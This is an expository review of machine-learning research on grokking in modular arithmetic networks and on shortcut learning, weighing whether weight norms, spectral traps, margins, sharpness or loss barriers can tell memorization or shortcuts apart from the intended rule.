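The standard task is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. With P = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with P = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using strong weight decay. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%.

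Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It uses rotations, much like the hand of a clock:

1. It converts a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)). Passing a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder.
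3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network. The five cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

To check this, they deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

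Training went through three phases. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation mechanism, although training and test loss stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized solution, and test loss fell only in this phase. So during the second phase, the network was learning the correct rule while its test loss looked like that of a network that had only memorized the training pairs.

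### Why weight decay could favour the rule

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on efficiency. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing circuit can reach the same training loss with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay penalizes the norm, so once both circuits exist, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the memorizing circuit and relying on the generalizing one.

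This account also implies that grokking needs a minimum amount of data. Suppose memorizing adds 1 to the sum of squared weights for each training example, while the rule adds 3,000 however many examples there are. With 2,000 examples, memorizing gives the smaller sum, and with 4,000 the rule does. In the modular arithmetic experiments in *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), ordinary training did not produce grokking with 25% or less of the possible pairs. Singh et al. also note that a network that has grokked can lose the rule if it trains further on too little data.

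Nanda and colleagues' results fit the efficiency account. Their networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or some other regularizer, and the sum of squared weights fell sharply in the last phase of training. If the account held generally, a drop in that sum after a network memorized its training data would be a promising sign that a rule was replacing the memorization.

### The dispute over the weight norm

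Manir and Rupa reported in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (March 2026) that networks of the same width grok at nearly the same weight norm. They trained six networks on addition modulo 97 and recorded the root-mean-square size of the weights when test accuracy reached 99%. In the table, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the delay is the number of steps between memorizing and grokking. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

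| Network | Width | Delay | Norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, GELU, 2 layers | 256 | 32,000 | 0.0695 |
| Fully connected, GELU, λ = 0.0005 | 512 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| Fully connected, GELU, λ = 0.001 | 512 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| Fully connected, ReLU, λ = 0.0005 | 512 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, λ = 1 | 512 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, λ = 5 | 512 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

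The five networks of width 512 had a mean norm of 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The ReLU network took about seven times as long to grok as the faster GELU network, but did so at almost the same norm. Manir and Rupa conclude that a network can reach the general solution when its norm is below a threshold, and that the other settings determine how fast it gets there.

The data don't establish such a threshold. Each row is a single run. In all six runs the norm dropped quickly and then levelled off, and grokking came when the norm was near its lowest value. Anything that happened late in training would have happened at a similar norm, whether or not the norm caused it. The two transformers' norms also differ by a factor of 1.6, and the one with stronger weight decay has the smaller norm, as one would expect if weight decay determined where the norm levelled off.

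In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (June 2026) tested directly whether the weight norm affects when grokking happens. They first let small fully connected networks train freely on modular addition and, like Manir and Rupa, found a narrow range of norms at grokking. With a modulus of 59, the norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data. This time, from some point after memorization, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They used 16 random seeds for each combination of norm and learning rate. The table shows the median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%.

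| Norm, relative to free training | Norm | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so no particular value was necessary, but a higher norm delayed grokking. In a finer sweep, the delay grew in proportion to e^(7.6ρ) up to ρ = 1.25, where ρ is the norm relative to its value in free training. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ over that range slightly more than doubled the delay. Above ρ = 1.25, the delay grew more slowly.

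Two controls support the claim that the weight norm itself affects when grokking happens. Rescaling the weights to the usual norm at every step caused no delay, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay at high norms. Rescaling them once and then training freely changed the grokking time by only about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back. Truong and colleagues accept that the faster grokking at low norms looks the same as the effect of stronger weight decay. They argue that the delay at high norms is different because weight decay can't produce such norms. However, the runs in that comparison used a weight decay of 1 or more, and the team separately reports that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63. The evidence that the norm affects timing is strong, but the norm's effect may be harder to separate from that of weak regularization than they suggest.

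The same experiment shows why the norm is a poor signal. After 1,000 steps at the lower learning rate, a typical network with a norm of 46.4 has memorized the training pairs but not yet grokked. After 28,000 steps, a typical network with a norm of 71.0 has learned the rule. A developer who chose the network with the lower norm would choose the one that had only memorized. With a smaller modulus, 31, and a norm 15% below the usual value, the networks memorized the pairs and did not grok within the time allowed. When norms are high, stopping a run too early can also mislead. At the learning rate of 0.001, no network with a relative norm of 1.30 had grokked by step 20,000, and Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents grokking.

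Other researchers have found grokking without any fall in the norm. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while its norm increased. They explain grokking by a change in how the network learns. At first training is "lazy", which means that the network behaves like a linear model built on the features it had at its random starting point:

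f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Such a model can fit the training examples but may generalize badly if its features don't suit the task. Later the features adapt, and test loss falls.

Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a simpler task, where the network must learn the square of one combination of D input numbers. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, but one that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. With a number of examples between these two amounts, a network can fit the data early and generalize late. Multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened this delay, and a small constant removed it. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain why earlier studies found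 a link between the norm and grokking.

Singh and colleagues also report rising norms without weight decay, but their design is weaker evidence against the efficiency account. They trained their networks partly to imitate the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. Their result shows that a network can learn the rule and have a large norm, but not that ordinary training would find the rule without weight decay. In their runs with neither imitation nor weight decay, the networks did not grok within 15,000 iterations.

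Another objection is that the ordinary weight norm can rise while a network generalizes. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights, which favours weights of zero, or the sum of each weight matrix's singular values, which favours matrices with a simple structure. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 grokked under either penalty, and under the first, the ordinary weight norm rose during generalization. They also prove that if the penalty favours solutions that generalize, and certain other conditions hold, the delay before generalization is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty.

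Because of that condition, anyone using a norm as a signal would need to know roughly what kind of rule to expect before choosing which norm to watch. In one of the paper's tasks, the rule is a linear formula in which only a few of many inputs count. The model learned this rule when training penalized the absolute values of the weights. With weight decay alone, test error changed abruptly, but the model didn't generalize.

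These findings are compatible. The counterexamples from Kumar and colleagues and from Notsawo and colleagues show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but the norm could still control the timing of grokking in networks like those of Truong and colleagues. None of the results identifies a value of the norm that separates models that memorized from models that learned the rule.

### Losing the rule again

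Most grokking experiments end soon after test accuracy rises. Prakash and Martin continued for far longer and found that the learned rule can disappear. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "anti-grokking". With ten digits, chance would be 10%, so the fall is not the collapse to chance they describe.

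A training-only signal would be valuable here because training accuracy does not show the decline. Prakash and Martin proposed two signals that need only the weights: the exponent α of the weight spectrum, with values below 2 indicating overfitting, and the number of correlation traps. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, concentrates on the traps and adds more results for modular addition.

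| | Memorized, before grokking | Best test accuracy | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, with weight decay: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Modular addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the digit network, α fell below 2 only after test accuracy had already dropped substantially, so it gave no advance warning. In the modular addition network, α rose from close to 2 at the best test accuracy to about 3.1, a value that the theory associates with good generalization, so a fixed alarm at α = 2 would have missed this case. Prakash and Martin attribute the rise to the network's unusual spectrum, which makes α hard to estimate, and recommend also inspecting the spectrum by eye.

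The traps were more consistent, appearing as test accuracy began to fall in both networks and in a GPT-2-style language model that had to combine pairs of facts, such as who someone's mother is and where she works. Changing the overall scale of the weights did not create traps in the earlier phases, so the traps don't merely reflect a growing weight norm. In the digit network, they were also visible in the first layer, where the strongest pattern changed from a smooth ring into something like an "8". This suggests that the layer had come to store particular training images.

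However, the table also shows that the count is zero both when a network has only memorized and when it generalizes best. A count of zero therefore doesn't show that a network ever learned a rule, although traps can reveal that it has lost one. The count is also only a rough guide to severity, since the digit network with weight decay developed traps even though its test accuracy fell only slightly.

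To find out which traps matter, Prakash and Martin replace one trap at a time with a random vector and measure how much the network's outputs change on random inputs. Larger output changes went with larger changes in test error. They call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and replacing such traps often lowered accuracy. The method therefore finds traps that the network relies on, which may not be the cause of its mistakes.

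Prakash and Martin also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, and found many. Neither model has a known history of grokking and decline against which to compare the counts, so their meaning is unclear. Prakash and Martin say that the counts alone don't establish harmful behaviour, and they warn against using them as universal safety scores.

### Measures built from the learned algorithm

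Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network added numbers, they measured how much of that mechanism was already present at earlier stages of training. They call these quantities progress measures.

The first, restricted loss, is the loss when the outputs keep only a constant and the waves that the rotation mechanism produces at the five frequencies. It starts to fall before the ordinary test loss does, because the mechanism works before it dominates the outputs. The second, excluded loss, is the training loss after removing only the five frequencies from the outputs. A memorizing network barely uses them, so at first its excluded loss falls along with its training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rises while the training loss stays flat, which shows that the network increasingly relies on the rule even for examples it has memorized.

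Excluded loss is close to an ideal signal for this task. It uses no held-out labels, and it begins to change thousands of epochs before test accuracy. But computing it requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. Those frequencies can't simply be reused for another network. When Manir and Rupa examined three networks that had grokked addition modulo 97, the five strongest frequencies were different in each. Both measures also require running the network on all possible pairs, which is feasible with 12,769 inputs but not with images or text.

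A third measure, how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, needs less information. It doesn't require knowing which frequencies matter, though one still has to know to look at frequencies. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when test loss was already falling, so its signal came later than those of the measures that need more prior knowledge. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen, and that larger models would need measures that don't depend on the task.

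### Expert routing in a large language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a task-independent signal in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with seven billion weights. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each input. An input's pathway is the sequence of experts it uses from layer to layer.

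They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, or saved copies, from OLMoE's pretraining and computed two metrics on training texts:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of edits needed to turn one text's sequence of experts into another's. It should fall if the model handles related texts in similar ways.
- **Pathway consistency** measures how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next for a single text, using the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the experts.

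Both metrics kept changing after the training loss on these texts levelled off, as pathways became more alike across texts and smoother across layers. Over the same period, results improved on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge, though mathematics and coding lagged more than the other two. Li and colleagues report strong correlations between the metrics and the benchmark results. They propose the metrics as a substitute for benchmark tests because they need almost no extra computation. The tests require some extra training in following instructions at every checkpoint. They also prove that, for a one-layer model, more structured pathways correspond to a better bound on error.

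The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from ten points in a single training run. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, including the number of training steps, will correlate with benchmark results that improve steadily. A useful test would compare models that trained equally long but generalized differently. The analysis also focuses on benchmark questions that the model ended up answering correctly and consistently, which builds a rise in accuracy into the data.

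It is also doubtful that the study observed memorization in the sense of fitting individual examples. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stays close to its final value. OLMoE saw most of its training data only about once, so the loss on a text could be low before the model had trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because the model combines things it learned from other texts, which earlier studies might have counted as generalization. The metrics may therefore track a shift from one kind of generalization to a broader kind. The criterion also can't be applied during training, because it depends on the loss at the final checkpoint.

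### From one task to another

A signal calibrated on one task carries over best to tasks that differ only in size. In Truong and colleagues' free-running networks, the norm at grokking rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97, roughly in proportion to the modulus raised to the power 0.38. With this formula and the norm for the smallest modulus, one could have predicted the norm for the largest almost exactly. The delay also followed nearly the same exponential law for the four moduli from 41 to 71 when the norm was measured relative to its usual value for each task. But finding that usual value requires training a network freely and watching its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the information the signal was supposed to replace.

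Changes in architecture cause larger errors. In Manir and Rupa's study, the network of width 256 grokked at three times the norm of the wider networks. In a small attention model without normalization layers, Truong and colleagues again found that the delay grew exponentially with the norm, but the exponent was about 15 instead of 7.5, so a 15% increase in the norm multiplied the delay by eleven instead of three.

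Large language models normally use some form of layer normalization. With layer normalization, the total norm no longer had a typical value at grokking, because the normalization cancels changes of scale in earlier layers. Only the norm of the final matrix, which converts the network's internal state into scores, still had a typical value. Holding that norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and holding the norm of an earlier part had a similar effect.

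Changing the task can matter as much. Truong and colleagues also tried sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether a few relevant bits, out of many, add up to an odd number. The norm at grokking again hardly changed with the learning rate, but unlike in modular addition, it shifted with the amount of training data. A norm calibrated on one training set would therefore be wrong for a larger one. They suggest, but did not test, that parity has many general solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

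None of these signals gives a developer a threshold that separates memorizing from learning a rule on a new architecture and an unfamiliar task. They are more useful for following one training run over time, where a sudden rise in correlation traps, for example, would be a good reason to test the network again. Real data often allow a proxy that fits as well as the intended rule, but the algorithmic tasks leave out this difficulty. Their held-out examples reveal whether the network has learned the intended rule, so these experiments can't show whether a signal would distinguish that rule from such a proxy.

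## Can they tell a shortcut from the intended rule?

Unlike an ordinary test set, a training-only signal could distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if the two leave different traces in the weights. Researchers look for such traces by building datasets in which they know the competing rules.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

The most direct experiment comes from Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They used pictures of simple objects that vary in four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation), with three values of each. They kept only the combinations in which all four cues change together, so any one cue is enough to classify every training picture. In such a "diagonal" dataset, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 medium green ellipses and class 3 large blue triangles.

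The other combinations show which cue a network learned. If it puts a small blue ellipse in class 1, it went by scale; if in class 2, by shape; and if in class 3, by colour. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network once per cue on all combinations, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue.

The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. All three scored near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while ResNet20 also used the other cues a little. When the researchers removed colour from the cues, the networks mostly used scale.

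To explain this order, they estimated each cue's complexity by labelling pictures by that cue alone and looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit the labels with under 1% training error. They also measured the size of each solution's basin of attraction, which is how far they could move a network's weights from a solution for one cue before retraining on the diagonal data led to a different cue.

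| Cue | Weights needed to fit it | Order of use by ResNet20 | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The order of use matches the order of complexity exactly. The order of the basins also matches, except that scale and shape are swapped. Networks that started far from a colour solution still ended up using colour, and so did most networks that started some way from an orientation solution. The loss surface was flatter around colour solutions than around orientation solutions.

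Scimeca and colleagues attribute both patterns to the number of weight settings that implement each rule. Earlier theory suggests that the probability of randomly drawn weights producing a function falls exponentially as the function's shortest description gets longer. Simple rules would occupy more of the weight space, so training would be more likely to find them. This tendency helps a network generalize when the intended rule is simple, but leads it to a simpler proxy if one exists.

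Training on the diagonal data almost never produced an orientation solution, so the researchers trained networks on the full set of combinations, labelled by orientation. For a fair comparison, they also trained the colour solutions on the full set, labelled by colour, and then measured the loss around both kinds of solution on the diagonal data. The comparison shows that a colour rule can sit in a flatter part of the loss landscape than an orientation rule. But nearly all the networks a developer would get from the diagonal data use colour, so the comparison does not show that flatness varies usefully among them.

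To train an orientation network for reference, a developer would need correctly labelled pictures in which colour and orientation disagree, but those pictures could simply go into the training set. Some of the difference in flatness may also come from the size of the weights, since the researchers measured curvature and basin size using weight changes of fixed length, and rescaling the weights affects those measurements.

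Flatness matched the networks' preferences less consistently in a second dataset, of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. If they had always preferred flatter solutions, the loss surface would have been steepest around the age solutions, but it was steepest around the gender solutions. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal data, which suggests that the networks also used a cue that the researchers had not labelled.

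Sharpness can also rise for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes models that generalize perfectly but become sharper when the correct decision boundary has to pass closer to the data. A sharp solution may therefore implement a demanding rule that the designers intended.

### Why a small norm and a large margin can favour the shortcut

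A small example shows how the norm and the margin can point to the wrong rule. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and each input consists of two numbers. The intended feature equals y, and the shortcut equals 3y. A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) computes the score

w₁ · y + w₂ · 3y

and answers with its sign. The margin is the score times y, which is w₁ + 3w₂ on every training example. The table compares three models with a margin of 1. Its last column gives the score when the shortcut changes sign, so that the input is (y, −3y).

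| Model | Weights | Squared norm | Score when the shortcut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | y |
| Shortcut only | (0, 0.333) | 0.111 | −y |
| Smallest weights | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.8y |

The model with the smallest weights relies mostly on the shortcut, because a unit of weight on the shortcut adds three times as much margin as a unit on the intended feature. Its squared norm is a tenth of the intended model's. Its normalized margin (margin divided by norm) is also the largest, at 3.16 compared with 1 for the intended model. It scores best on both signals, but it gets every answer wrong when the shortcut flips.

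If we swap the scales, so that the intended feature equals 3y and the shortcut equals y, the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 are (0.3, 0.1). When the shortcut flips, the score is 0.9y − 0.1y = 0.8y, so the model is always right. The norm and the margin are the same as before. More generally, if the shortcut is B times as large as the intended feature, the smallest weights give a score of y · (1 − B²)/(1 + B²) after the flip. The model goes from always right to always wrong as B passes 1, and B depends on how the inputs represent the two features.

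Sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, doesn't distinguish the three models in this example. With the loss ½(score − y)², the trace is 1² + 3² = 10 for every choice of weights.

When a linear model can separate the classes, ordinary training (gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss) converges to the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can lead the model to learn a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it.

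In their experiment, one input always equalled the label, and another was a shortcut that was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% training accuracy but stayed below 40% on the test, although the reliable input alone would have given it a perfect score.

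The model got the roughly 100 exceptions right by memorizing their noise. Suppose it adds up the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and uses γ times the sum as its weights on the noise. This raises the margin on each exception by about 298γ, because the weights include that example's own noise. On the other examples, the effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 173γ. The model can therefore correct the exceptions without making its other answers wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that, with few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the reliable feature does. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

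A held-out test set would partly reveal this failure. On new data, the model was right on about 90% of the examples that fit the shortcut and 30% of those that didn't. If the two kinds were mixed nine to one, as in training, its overall accuracy would be about 84%, well below its training accuracy.

Training margins also offer a clue, because while a model relies on a shortcut, its margins are larger on examples that fit the shortcut than on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that if all the margins are equal, and there are more examples than weights, the model uses only the reliable feature. They designed loss functions that penalize margins above a set point, and found that these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. But when a shortcut has no exceptions, equal margins can't distinguish it from the intended rule. For example, all three models in the table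 above have a margin of exactly 1 on every training example.

### Shortcuts when the margin is controlled

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the pull toward large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, this kernel stays constant during training. One can then split the network's output into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

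Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks on data that form clusters. Most examples belong to clusters that fit the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters that contradict it. Patterns that point toward larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the pattern for cluster k has the size

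π_k · m_k / (s² + π_k · m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, both with m = 1. If s² = 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence. If s² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. The shortcut's lasting influence therefore comes from the scatter of the examples as well as their numbers.

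A test of the margin explanation added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margins from growing. As the penalty gets stronger, the relative weights of the patterns approach those of a network trained with squared error. That network never maximized the margin, but it still gives the larger clusters more influence.

This is consistent with the proof about equal margins. Puli and colleagues assumed a feature that equals the label exactly, so a model can use it to give every example the same margin. In the clustered data every feature is noisy, so no linear model can make all the margins equal, and the best compromise depends mostly on the common examples.

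Lim and colleagues also turned the kernel into a measure they call availability. For a list g of labels, +1 or −1, on the training inputs, and the kernel matrix K for those inputs, availability is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. It is high if the labels line up with patterns that the network learns fast. The researchers computed it for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where 95% of water birds appear against water and 95% of land birds against land, and on CelebA, where hair colour is the label and most blonde people are women. In both datasets, the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels.

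The measure can flag a shortcut only if someone already suspects it. Lim and colleagues found their shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions on test data. The measure also needs training examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. If they agree on every training example, both produce the same list g and therefore the same availability.

Results for linear networks might not carry over to networks that learn new features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, and a third input usually agrees with the label. Neither of the first two inputs is informative by itself, but the third is, so the weights on it grow exponentially fast. Once the network has large margins on the examples that fit the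 shortcut, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the intended rule stays suppressed.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with data that would be enough to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule too. It keeps the shortcut, and separate groups of units carry the two rules, so a single number for the whole network would mix the effects of both.

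### Does weight decay remove shortcuts?

If shortcuts had large norms, weight decay would eventually drive a network away from them, and a falling norm would be a sign of progress. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this happens, and that grokking is a special case. Their argument is that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few directions, which requires large weights there, while the intended rule spreads it over many features. For a learning rate η and weight decay λ, they derive a delay before the network abandons the shortcut that grows in proportion to

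(1 / ηλ) · ln(V_shortcut / V_intended)

where each V is the squared norm of the weights that implement a rule. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in squared norm, this expression comes to about 23,000 steps.

The derivation assumes that the shortcut has the larger norm, but in the worked example it has the smaller one. The paper is also inconsistent, because its definition gives the shortcut the larger norm, yet one of its reasons for expecting networks to learn the shortcut first is that the shortcut has the smaller norm.

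Truong and Truong tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs with a different border colour for each class. They then tested the networks on pictures without borders. The runs below used a small convolutional network, and the border matched the class in 95% of training pictures.

| Weight decay | Fall in squared norm from its peak | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Under 1% | 58–69% |
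| 0.05 to 0.3 | Up to 22% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 42–64% | 26–44% |

The paper interprets the table as support for three regimes, in which weak weight decay leaves the shortcut in place, medium decay removes it after a delay, and strong decay prevents learning. But accuracy on clean pictures was highest with the weakest decay, where the norm hardly fell. Someone who took a growing norm as a sign of a shortcut, as the paper recommends, would have rejected the best networks in this sweep. The predicted relationship between delay and weight decay did not hold either.

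Larger networks fitted the account better. A ResNet18 with batch normalization reached clean accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A version with group normalization, which rescales groups of channels within each image, lost about as much of its norm at a weight decay of 0.1 (67%, compared with 66% for batch normalization) but reached a clean accuracy of only 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is not enough to make a network stop using the shortcut. This comparison of architectures used a single random seed.

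The account's predictions were less accurate for natural shortcuts. The paper lists six predictions and counts all six as correct for modular arithmetic, five for the coloured borders, four for CelebA and two for Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background stayed between 7% and 10% at every weight decay. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles and the shortcut was blond hair, accuracy on the worst-performing combination fell slightly as weight decay rose, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong say the predictions failed because the two rules don't separate cleanly by norm in these datasets. Checking for such a separation requires knowing which networks use the shortcut.

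When the border matched the class in every training picture, clean accuracy was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes. Weight decay did not stop the network from relying on this perfect shortcut. A warning would matter most in this case, but the account gives no time at which the network would stop using the shortcut.

Penalizing the norm of the weights can even create reliance on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the intended features, but other features correlate with them. With enough data and no penalty, the model learns on average no dependence on the irrelevant features, but it learns some when a penalty on the squared weights is added.

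For example, suppose the label equals the intended feature, an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both features have variance 1. Without a penalty and with unlimited data, the weights are (1, 0). With a penalty of 0.5 times the squared norm, they become (0.53, 0.25). The squared norm falls from 1 to 0.35, and the model relies partly on the irrelevant feature, because splitting the prediction between two correlated features takes smaller weights than using only one.

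Developers usually tune such a penalty to minimize error on held-out, in-distribution data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that minimizes this error lies in a range where raising the penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. In their setting, a developer who tunes this way therefore accepts some dependence on the shortcut.

Other penalties don't solve the problem. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) consider a linear model in which a shortcut and a causal feature are perfectly correlated. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights may keep either feature and drop the other, while a penalty on the squared weights shrinks both. They find that a penalty can single out the shortcut if it reflects good estimates of how much each feature affects the outcome, but those estimates are information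 about the world, not a property of the trained weights.

### Loss barriers between models

Each of these signals is a number computed for a single network. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues instead compared networks in pairs. They took 100 copies of BERT that others had fine-tuned on the sentence-inference dataset MNLI with different random seeds. As in the study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the copies had similar in-distribution accuracy but differed on HANS, the test set that exposes shortcuts.

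For two copies with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the loss of the mixtures αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a straight line between the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

If both copies have a loss of 0.4 and their midpoint has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. Juneja and colleagues used a refinement called the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the path. They sorted the copies into two clusters, with low barriers between copies in the same cluster.

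The clusters corresponded to different strategies. The 12 copies in the smaller cluster mostly treated sentences as bags of words and assumed that one sentence followed from another if their words overlapped. On HANS pairs where this gives the wrong answer, they averaged 9.6% accuracy, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. The two clusters had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, at 83.9% and 84.4%. Cluster membership predicted behaviour on the HANS pairs much better than sharpness did.

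The barriers were also informative when the researchers measured them on the training data alone. Of the signals tested on shortcuts so far, this one comes closest to what a developer would want, because it separated networks that an ordinary test set barely distinguishes. In a second task, judging whether two questions have the same meaning, most models also stayed in their cluster as fine-tuning continued, so a developer might be able to predict the final strategy from an early measurement.

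But the barriers did not separate a shortcut from the intended rule. The larger cluster still got 70% of the word-overlap pairs wrong, and its models tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it forms a grammatical unit within it. Without HANS, a developer would see two clusters but could not tell what either had learned. Cluster size would not help either. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a single model out of 48 stood apart from the rest, and it did best on sentences from new sources.

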